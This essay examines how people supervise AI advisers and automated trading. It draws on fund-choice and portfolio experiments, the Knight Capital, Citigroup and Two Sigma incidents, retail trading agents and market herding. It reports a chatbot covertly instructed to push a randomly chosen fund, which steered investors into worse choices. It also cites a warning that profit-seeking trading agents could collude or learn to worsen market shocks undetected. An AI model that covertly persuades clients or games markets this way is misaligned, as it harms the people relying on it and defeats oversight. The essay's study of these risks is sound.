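If a banker's name makes clients 7 percentage points more likely to follow advice that is right 70% of the time, they make about 2.8 more right decisions per 100. If the advice is right half the time, the name doesn't change the number of right decisions. If it is right 40% of the time, clients make about 1.4 more wrong decisions per 100. Yang and colleagues also warn of this risk, and recommend that firms keep monitoring the quality of advice that has a human in the loop.

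The effect also means that an adviser and a client may not be two separate safeguards. Clients may examine a recommendation less carefully if the firm tells them an adviser has reviewed it, so a firm that advertises a weak human check could leave them with less protection than if it had said nothing.

### Telling good advice from bad

The Ontario experiment also varied the quality of the suggestions. Participants answered three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they would need the money, and the researchers classed them as conservative, balanced or growth investors. Some received a sound suggestion for their type, such as 20% in shares for a conservative investor. Others received an unsound one, such as 75% in shares for the same type of investor. A further group received none.

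The Ontario Securities Commission reports that people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. Most people would have invested closer to the sound suggestion anyway, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean they were good at spotting bad advice. The average growth investor who received no suggestion put 57% in shares, which is much closer to the 80% in the sound suggestion than to the 15% in the unsound one. On the researchers' measure, which squares the gap for each type of asset, that average portfolio was about 83% closer to the sound suggestion. The equivalent figures are 70% for balanced investors and 19% for conservative ones.

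A better test is how far each suggestion moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

| Investor type | Share held with no suggestion | Sound suggestion, and share then held | Unsound suggestion, and share then held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 20%, held 28% | 75%, held 45% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60%, held 47% | 20%, held 35% |
| Growth | 57% | 80%, held 63% | 15%, held 50% |

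(All percentages are of the portfolio held in company shares.)

Sound suggestions moved people's allocations by 6 or 7 percentage points, and unsound ones by 6 to 10. People discounted the unsound suggestions somewhat, moving a smaller part of the distance towards them, but these suggestions were mostly much further away. With $20,000 to invest, a conservative investor who received the unsound suggestion put about $9,000 in shares instead of $7,000.

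People also did not discount unsound advice more when it came from one source than from another. They reported almost as much trust in it as in sound advice, and trust differed by at most 2.8% between any two groups. In an earlier round of the experiment, people followed unsound suggestions more closely than sound ones. The unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, which was far too much by normal standards but was what most people wanted. A client may agree with a recommendation only because it matches what she already thought.

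Whether a portfolio is sound for someone is always partly a matter of judgement. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by offering two funds, one of which was certain to leave the investor with more money. Both tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. An investor who pays in *x* units each time therefore ends up with the index's growth multiplied by

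0.91(*x* − 2) for fund A, or 0.97(*x* − 6) for fund B

The two funds leave the same amount invested after fees when *x* is about 66.7. An investor who pays in 50 units has 43.68 invested in fund A or 42.68 in fund B, so A is better however the index performs. With 100 units, the amounts are 89.18 in A and 91.18 in B, so B is better. Investors had to set the amount before they saw the exact fees, and then they chose a fund.

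A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini discussed the choice of fund with some of the investors. The researchers had instructed it to promote one fund, chosen at random, and didn't tell the investors. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instruction.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
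|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human financial adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one.

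Investors rejected 34.4% of the neutral chatbot's bad recommendations and 12.8% of its good ones. If 1,000 such investors used a chatbot that recommended the worse fund 5% of the time, they would reject about 17 of its 50 bad recommendations and about 122 of its 950 good ones, leaving about 154 wrong choices. There would be 50 wrong choices if the chatbot's recommendations took effect automatically, and about 363 if the investors had no advice. By the earlier formula, the investors' review would lead to fewer errors than automatic acceptance would only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 27% of the time.

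Knowing more about investing gave only limited protection against bad advice. People who paid in at least 67 units, for whom fund B was better, tended to be more financially literate. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of them may have chosen correctly by following a simple rule, such as always picking the lower percentage fee, which a chatbot could easily argue them out of.

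However, choosing the worse fund cost someone paying in 100 units only about 6p on average, which is hardly worth a careful calculation. A client moving £400,000 has much more reason to check, since 2% of that is £8,000. But real fees are harder to compare than these two, and many investors pay more than they need to for funds that track the same index.

### Disclosure and human advisers

In one version of the experiment, telling investors that the adviser had an interest in their choice did not detectably protect them from biased advice. The chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. The uncertainty in these figures allows for an improvement of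 up to about 9 points, but even that would leave most investors in the worse fund.

The disclosure may have failed because it didn't reveal the size of the bonus or which fund triggered it, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way to correct. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms instead check for such recommendations directly, and not recommend a product if an equivalent one always pays more, unless something about the client justifies it. Software could do much of this comparison, and the check wouldn't depend on the client becoming suspicious.

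The bank's chatbot was also more persuasive than people without financial training, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. They had less influence than the chatbot by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined. This difference could easily be chance, and the comparison is imprecise because only 200 investors spoke to a professional.

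A difference in design may explain why people in the German experiment, by contrast, followed advice more when a banker was involved. Those customers received only a short recommendation, and mainly the label varied. In the fund experiment, the chatbot and the human advisers each made their own case in conversation. Clients may prefer a human source but find a chatbot's arguments more convincing. If so, a chatbot's arguments sent under a banker's name could be more persuasive than either alone, though neither experiment tested this.

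Greubel and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. Investors most often sent a single message, whether to a chatbot or a person, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's advantage. When GPT-5 mini rated each conversation from 1 to 9 for persuasiveness, the chatbot averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, which could have biased its ratings, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

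Investors were almost as satisfied with the bad advice as with the good advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm might detect a problem from a gap like this across thousands of clients. But a typical client who ended up in the worse fund wouldn't complain.

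### Approving every change

The clients described so far faced a single choice, but Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser that kept asking for approval over several years. The service began in August 2017 in French workplace savings plans. It proposed a portfolio to each saver and later sent an email whenever the portfolio had drifted too far from the agreed mix, about once a year on average. Nothing changed until the saver logged in and accepted the proposal, so the service was at level 5 on the ten-level scale described earlier.

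After joining the service, savers logged in about 0.28 more times a month than before, against a sample average of about one login a month, and the increase lasted beyond the month in which they joined. This is encouraging, because complacent savers might have stopped looking at their accounts, but savers can log in without examining the proposals. The extra trades came from accepting the service's suggestions, while trades that savers initiated themselves didn't change significantly, so some of the extra logins may have been just to click "accept".

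The alerts changed savers' behaviour. Bianchi and Brière compared savers who used the service with people who had started to sign up but declined, and worked out when those people would have received an alert. After an alert, users moved the percentage they held in shares about 4 percentage points closer to the agreed level than the comparison group did. The gap averaged 6.2 points when an alert went out.

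Asking savers for approval also cost them very little. They sometimes ignored a proposal or acted late, but their returns were only about 0.025% a year lower than if the service had made every change automatically, which is less than €9 a year on the average plan of €34,811. The losses were larger at times, because savers were less likely to follow the proposals during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020. Restoring the agreed mix after a fall means buying more shares when people are most likely to hesitate.

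Savers who joined the service also earned about 2.6% a year more than before, relative to the comparison group. This is harder to interpret, because they chose to join. Fewer than 8% of those who began signing up went through with it, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture. They also held more in shares after joining. (Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data.)

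The proposals in this service mostly restored a mix that the saver had already accepted, so savers probably had few serious errors to catch. The study therefore can't show whether they would have refused a bad proposal. It does weaken the objection that clients who keep the final say will lose a lot of money through neglect. For simple rebalancing, a firm can apparently ask for approval at almost no cost to the average client.

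### After a visible loss

A client who keeps using an AI adviser will eventually see it do badly. In a second experiment, Han and Ko gave 294 South Korean investors three rounds of AI advice. The first round went well for everyone, but in the second, some learned that the recommended fund had lost money. After this one failure, their trust fell by an amount that psychologists would normally call a large effect. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the experiment varied the outcome and the explanation, not the kind of adviser, so it doesn't show that investors would have forgiven a human more easily.

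The "error" in this experiment was a loss, but sound advice can also lead to losses. A client who judges her adviser by losses will also overlook bad advice when the market rises. In the fund experiment, someone in the worse fund could still see her savings grow, and she would have to calculate what she would have earned in the other fund to discover that hers was worse.

Some participants then read an explanation of the loss, which discussed causes such as a fall in biotechnology shares and the danger of concentrating money in one area. The explanation restored their trust, with some evidence that it ended up higher than before the loss. Participants with greater financial literacy lost more trust after the failure and regained more over the following round.

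That helps a firm whose advice deserves the trust. But the explanation described why the fund had fallen and did not improve the next recommendation, and a firm with a poor system could send its clients the same kind of message. The results are also self-reports of feelings and intentions. In the Ontario experiment, people reported similar trust in suggestions that they followed to very different degrees, so clients who say they have regained or lost trust may not act accordingly on the next recommendation.

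## Supervising systems that trade on their own

Unlike the French savers, someone supervising a system that trades on its own doesn't approve each change. She has three jobs left: to set limits beforehand, to watch for signs of trouble, and to stop the system if she sees any. The cost of a mistake then depends on how fast she reacts. Roughly,

loss = *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

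where *r* is the loss per minute while the system misbehaves. Limits reduce *r*, good alerts shorten the time to notice, and clear instructions shorten the time to decide.

### The controls, from testing to review

An algorithm that sells £800 million of shares for a pension scheme over an eight-hour day should sell about £1.67 million a minute.

The firm first tests the system on past prices or in a simulated market, so that it can't place real orders. The tests should include bad days, such as one when the price feed fails. The firm can then let the system trade on a small scale, perhaps in one company's shares. The firm can learn a lot from testing a program with fixed rules, because the program will do the same thing again in the same situation. Tests are weaker evidence of how an AI agent built on a language model will behave, because it may react differently to a slightly reworded news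 story or after the supplier updates the model.

Firms also limit the price and size of orders, and software checks each order before it is sent. A trader can't override a hard limit, while a soft limit only produces a warning. Suppose the firm caps sales at £5 million a minute, three times the planned speed. If the algorithm goes wrong and the trader takes ten minutes to stop it, it can sell at most £50 million. Without the cap, it could sell the whole £800 million in that time. But a limit that is too tight blocks good trades, and staff get used to lifting it, while one that is too loose never blocks anything.

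During the day, the trader gets real-time alerts when the algorithm departs from its plan. If she is worried, she can use a stop function, often called a kill switch, which cancels orders that haven't yet traded and blocks new ones. It can't reverse completed trades. A trader who isn't sure the alarm is real has a reason to wait, because halting the sale at £300 million on a false alarm would leave the scheme with £500 million of shares that it wanted to sell.

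Finally, the firm reviews what happened, compares the trades with the instructions and checks whether its limits still make sense.

The EU and the United States both regulate these controls. The EU's requirements, set out in MiFID II and its technical standards, apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The US market access rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to a market. Both sets of rules apply whether or not the algorithm uses AI.

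| Control | EU rules under MiFID II | US market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Firms test new or substantially changed algorithms away from the live market, and a designated person authorises their release | No specific test, but controls must be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks |
| Limits | Limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages sent | Blocks on orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates |
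| Alerts | The trader and independent risk staff monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Surveillance staff immediately receive reports of completed trades |
| Stop function | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | No explicit requirement |
| Review | Yearly self-assessment and validation | Review at least once a year, which the chief executive certifies |

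The EU rules require human involvement at particular points in the process but don't require anyone to approve individual trades. For example, once a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The American rule relies more on automatic blocks. It doesn't explicitly require a stop function, but a firm that can't halt a faulty system may still break its general duty to control its risks, as one broker did.

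### Knight Capital

In 2012, an order router nearly ruined Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The router was ordinary software, not AI, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it failed.

The router took large "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete, and hadn't retested Power Peg after the change. As a result, Power Peg on the eighth server could keep sending child orders after the parent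 order was filled.

On 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff at 8:01 in the morning. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30, referring to the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the messages, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read. The SEC nevertheless considered them an opportunity to fix the fault before trading began.

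Knight had apparently given nobody the job of checking these emails, so this was not complacency, which requires someone who should have been checking and checked too little.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Over about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. It lost more than $460 million, which is an average of

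$460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million per minute

At that rate, a five-minute delay cost about $51 million on average. The loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions, so some five-minute periods may have cost much more than others.

People at Knight were watching the whole time, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. But the monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, enough to pass that limit in less than a second, which was too fast for any human to react but not for a simple automatic block.

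The staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The information condition failed before the market opened, because the warnings reached people who had no reason to read them. After that, the main problem was authority, because Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They kept looking for the cause when they should have stopped the trading first. In terms of the formula, staff noticed the problem fairly quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do.

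Knight had also missed earlier chances to find its weaknesses. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, it never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the new code, which would have taken a few minutes, could have prevented the later failure.

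### Citigroup's London desk

In the next case, which didn't involve AI either, an ordinary trading algorithm carried out an order containing a typing mistake. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion.

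The trader checked the total before continuing, but the field the trader looked at showed the number of units multiplied by a price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the full list ran to about 40 screens. The warning about the size of the whole basket showed no figure, again because of missing data. The pop-up offered two options, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the list. A final pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

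| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

(The values don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

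Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The number of warnings, 711, was itself a sign that something was badly wrong, even to someone who read none of them. The intended $58 million basket was spread over 349 stocks, an average of about $166,000 each, while the soft limits started at $50 million for one stock and $100 million for the basket. The intended trade should therefore have set off very few warnings, if any. Whether the trader would have seen a long list as a sign of trouble depends on how often the desk's larger baskets produced one, because people learn to dismiss a warning that usually means nothing.

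The trader had enough authority, since one click could have cancelled everything. The information condition failed because the screen's design buried the important part among more than enough information, and one of the figures was false. Independence also failed, because the same person entered the order, checked it and overrode the warnings.

Other people at Citigroup were also monitoring the trades, but they did no better. The staff who normally monitored such trades were on leave and had handed over to a team that mainly handled client orders. That team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. When the market fell, it phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of those alerts. This team emailed the first 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply,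 and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to recognise the mistake. At 9:07, a separate risk system showed the desk $800 million short when the trader expected it to be $1.075 billion long. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. Unlike the 711 warnings, the risk system gave the trader a single number to compare with a clear expectation. Even so, at the average rate of selling, about $350 million of sales took place in those three and a half minutes.

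The FCA points out that a hard limit on the value of the basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but London had none. Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. In March 2020, it raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed that change until after the incident. Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London within two weeks of the incident. That limit would block a $444 billion basket but not a $3 billion one, which would still be over 50 times what the trader meant to sell, so the firm also tightened its limits on individual stocks.

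The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaching the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading (PRA's *Final Notice* (2024)).

### Two Sigma

Anyone who looked at the right screen at Knight or Citigroup could see within minutes that something was wrong, but the trouble at Two Sigma lasted for years. Two Sigma is a New York investment firm whose computer models choose what its funds buy and sell. Its case is the closest of the three to AI, although the fault lay in who could change the models, not in how they worked.

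By March 2019, Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models that could harm clients' returns. The models depended on settings that staff could alter without proper controls, and the firm didn't fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma made investments for its clients that it otherwise wouldn't have made. The SEC (2025) charged the firm with breaching its duty to clients by failing to address known weaknesses, and with related compliance and supervision failures. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

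Limits on price and size would have been useless here, because a model with altered settings still sends orders of a normal size at normal prices. A person watching the trades would also have noticed little unless she knew what the model would have bought with its proper settings. Controls on the settings themselves could have worked: a lock, a second person's approval for each change, and a record of who changed what.

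The failure was one of authority. Employees had the competence and information to identify the problem, but either they couldn't get it fixed or the people who could fix it didn't.

The SEC also found that Two Sigma broke a whistleblower protection rule because its agreements with departing employees required them to state that they hadn't filed a complaint with a government agency. The SEC treated this as a separate violation and didn't say that it caused the delay. Still, terms like this make people reluctant to report problems, and the firm's slowness in dealing with its models suggests that it needed such reports.

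### Agents that trade for retail investors

All three firms had risk departments, and regulators could punish them for using those departments badly. Ordinary investors can now supervise trading agents without a risk department or the threat of such punishment.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents to trade shares. It added options soon after and said on 1 July that cryptocurrencies would be next. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public, SoFi and Coinbase, all launched between March and June. Charles Schwab has nearly the opposite policy, keeping unauthorised agents out and letting approved ones read but not trade.

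The customer approves the connection when she chooses an agent, links it to a dedicated account and gives it instructions. Robinhood then sends a notification to her phone for every trade, and she can disconnect the agent at any time. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale.

Of these safeguards, the dedicated account is probably the most useful, because it works when she isn't paying attention. If she puts $2,000 in it and the agent only buys shares without borrowing, she can't lose more than $2,000. But someone who sells options can lose more than she received for them, so the protection depends on which trades the broker permits.

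The notifications are a weaker protection. If the agent makes 40 trades a day and she spends a minute on each, checking them takes 40 minutes a day, and she will probably start ignoring the notifications long before the agent makes a serious mistake. Knight's staff did much the same with 97 emails. A notification also shows what the agent bought but not whether the purchase was sensible. Disconnecting the agent prevents new trades but doesn't sell what it has already bought, so she has to decide what to do with positions she didn't choose.

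Testing is the biggest gap. A firm that trades by algorithm in the EU must test the algorithm before using it. Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools and tells customers that it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. Under its disclosures, customers also bear all the risk of the agents' trades. The company that made an agent may have tested it, but perhaps not for trading. Customers have no simulated market where they can see how the agent behaves when prices fall by 10%.

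A reasonable argument for Robinhood's approach is that people have always been free to trade badly with their own money, and that the customer picks the agent, decides how much to risk and can leave. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presents the service as giving ordinary traders the kind of tools that institutions have. But institutions also have hard limits, independent monitoring and people whose job is to use the stop function. Without these safeguards, a customer's automated trading is riskier than a professional's.

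On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions and requested a reply by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether existing rules can apply to agents, and whether platforms could avoid normal investor protections by calling agents third-party tools. They also urged the SEC to return to a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, which covered conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The letter, which Finder describes as a request for information, doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

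Existing law offers some protection. The market access rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, and it makes no exception for those who use software to do it. A broker that sends an agent's orders to the market must therefore block any that exceed the customer's credit limit or have an obviously wrong price or size. This would stop an agent from buying $2 million of shares with $2,000, but not from spending the $2,000 on a company that is about to fail, or from trading so often that the costs use up the account. For these accounts, only the customer is in a position to judge whether such trades are wise.

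### When many agents react to the same news

The lawmakers also asked about herding, in which many agents that learned from similar data could independently arrive at the same trade. Unlike the problems at Knight, Citigroup and Two Sigma, herding doesn't require a malfunction. The Bank of England examined it in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that widespread use of autonomous agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended.

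A simple model shows why a supervisor inside one firm can't see this coming. Suppose bad news pushes share prices down by *x*, and agents respond to the fall by selling. For every 1% that prices fall, their selling pushes prices down by a further *g*%. That fall leads to more selling, and so on, so the total fall is

*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. If the news alone would lower prices by 2% and the agents react in various ways that partly cancel out, *g* might be 0.3, and prices fall by about 2.9%. If most of them react alike, *g* might be 0.8, and prices fall by 10%. At 1 or above, the selling keeps feeding itself until something outside the model stops it.

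Suppose 200 firms of equal size run these agents, and *g* is 0.8. A supervisor at one firm sees her agent sell a modest amount after bad news, within all its limits and for a sensible reason. If she stops it, *g* drops to 0.796 and the total fall shrinks only from 10% to 9.8%, while her clients are left holding shares that the other firms are selling. Even with authority, competence, time and complete information about her own firm, she would have no good way to prevent the crash.

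The model leaves out investors who buy when shares become cheap, and they would lower *g*. Human traders also herd by copying one another, so the effect of AI on herding depends on whether agents would be more alike than the people they replace. They might be if most firms build them on a few companies' language models, but firms also give their agents different data and instructions, which would make them less alike.

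The Bank is trying to answer this by experiment. In April 2026, it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was working with other authorities to test for herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Its Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to find out which features of their design cause herding. This is a good way to study the problem before it happens, but the agents trade against other simulated agents, so the results may not carry over to a market full of people.

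The danger is still mostly in the future. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, says agents still have limited use in systemically important functions. That fits the survey in which only about two firms gave agents broad autonomy. But officials have become more worried. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

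These two positions are compatible, since the first was about the present and the second about what could happen. Hall had raised the possibility much earlier. In a 2024 speech summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he suggested that a trading system built to maximise profit might learn to profit by making a market shock worse. That would be harder to detect than ordinary herding, because the agent's trades would look like a reasonable response to the shock.

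The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had already argued in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic, and that regulators' frameworks weren't built with autonomous agents in mind. Seers (2026) read the speech as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough.

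Breeden suggested a few safeguards that could work across a whole market, such as having developers build public policy goals into an agent's objectives so that it would hold back from selling into a panic. Competition would make this hard to sustain unless everyone had to follow the same rule, because an agent that held back would lose money to those that didn't, just as the supervisor who stopped her agent would.

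She also suggests a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. Such a halt gives people time to find out what is happening and, unlike a stop function at one firm, applies to every seller at once.

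A switch that stopped only the AI agents would be riskier. If agents made up a large share of buyers as well as sellers, stopping them all would leave fewer buyers for anyone who still needed to sell, and prices could fall further. Whoever controlled the switch would also face the same decision as Knight's staff, with less information about each firm's systems and far more money at stake.

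## Methods for helping reviewers catch errors

Researchers have tried several ways to help people catch more of an AI's errors, though most of the experiments did not involve investment. Some methods change what reviewers see, and others change which cases they get or what their employers reward. Each method's effect matters when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

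If an adviser writes down her own view of a case before seeing the software's recommendation, she can compare the two. The German bankers worked this way, but that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's rating first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw these only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

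| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI with a forcing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.)

The forcing methods more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better. The methods also seem to have lowered people's success by about 5 points when the AI was right, so the overall score hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing methods reduced reliance on correct answers.

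This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If the same rates held for 1,000 cases and an AI that was wrong in 5% of them, people would get about 10 more of the 50 cases right where the AI was wrong, and about 48 more of the 950 cases wrong where the AI was right. An advice firm should therefore use the method only where errors are common or expensive.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that the benefit of judging first can also disappear once people see the AI's answer. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw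 the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

A firm that has an adviser record her view before seeing the software's answer probably shouldn't let her quietly replace it afterwards. It could keep her first answer and send any disagreement with the software to a second adviser. Agudo and colleagues didn't test this, but it would preserve the judgement she made before the AI could influence her.

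Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They also take time, and people dislike them. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *Communications of the ACM* reports one expert's view that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to accept the extra effort than consumers, who usually abandon such systems.

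No published study appears to have compared the two orders in investment using advice with known errors.

### Explanations that make checking easier

When software explains a recommendation, an adviser could spot a bad reason, but she may instead treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. Buçinca and colleagues say this is probably why explanations can increase deference, and *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations more often. Ziadeh and Knoche's review found conflicting evidence on which kinds of explanation help.

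Many of these results may arise because people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this account. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, and full explanations reduced it more. When a suggested path is marked on the network, people can add up its length, so the explanation is almost a proof.

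Most explanations of investment advice give reviewers little to check. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean pension savers to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed them either a cautious or an aggressive AI portfolio and let them revise. Half also read a short paragraph on how the portfolio balanced return and stability, which was too general to give them anything to check. About 32% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into savers' final portfolios without the paragraph, compared with 41% with it, a gap that could be due to chance. Neither portfolio was deliberately wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help savers reject bad advice.

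An advice firm could help advisers catch more errors by linking each factual claim to its source. Beside "no debts", for example, the screen could show the date of the client's last meeting and a link to the relevant page of the notes. If that page mentions a £60,000 loan, the adviser could find it in seconds. The firm would need to do some programming, and the adviser would spend a little time reading. The closest test in finance is a lending experiment in which seeing the factors behind an AI's recommendation made evaluators' overrides more accurate. A link can't help much in checking a 6% forecast for shares, since no document contains the right answer.

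### Stating uncertainty

Software can also show the adviser how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. This helps only if the estimates are accurate. For example, about 90% of the recommendations marked as 90% certain should be sound.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people did no better when the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure than when it gave only an explanation. A general warning may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis in which warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt the AI's bias. In the game-show experiment, knowing the AI's accuracy protected people from a poor AI. But loan specialists gained less from an exact risk score than from a yes or no, so more detail about probability isn't always more useful.

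The confidence level that software reports reflects only what it can take into account. If a client's record wrongly lists no debts, the software may report 97% confidence in recommending an investment she can't afford.

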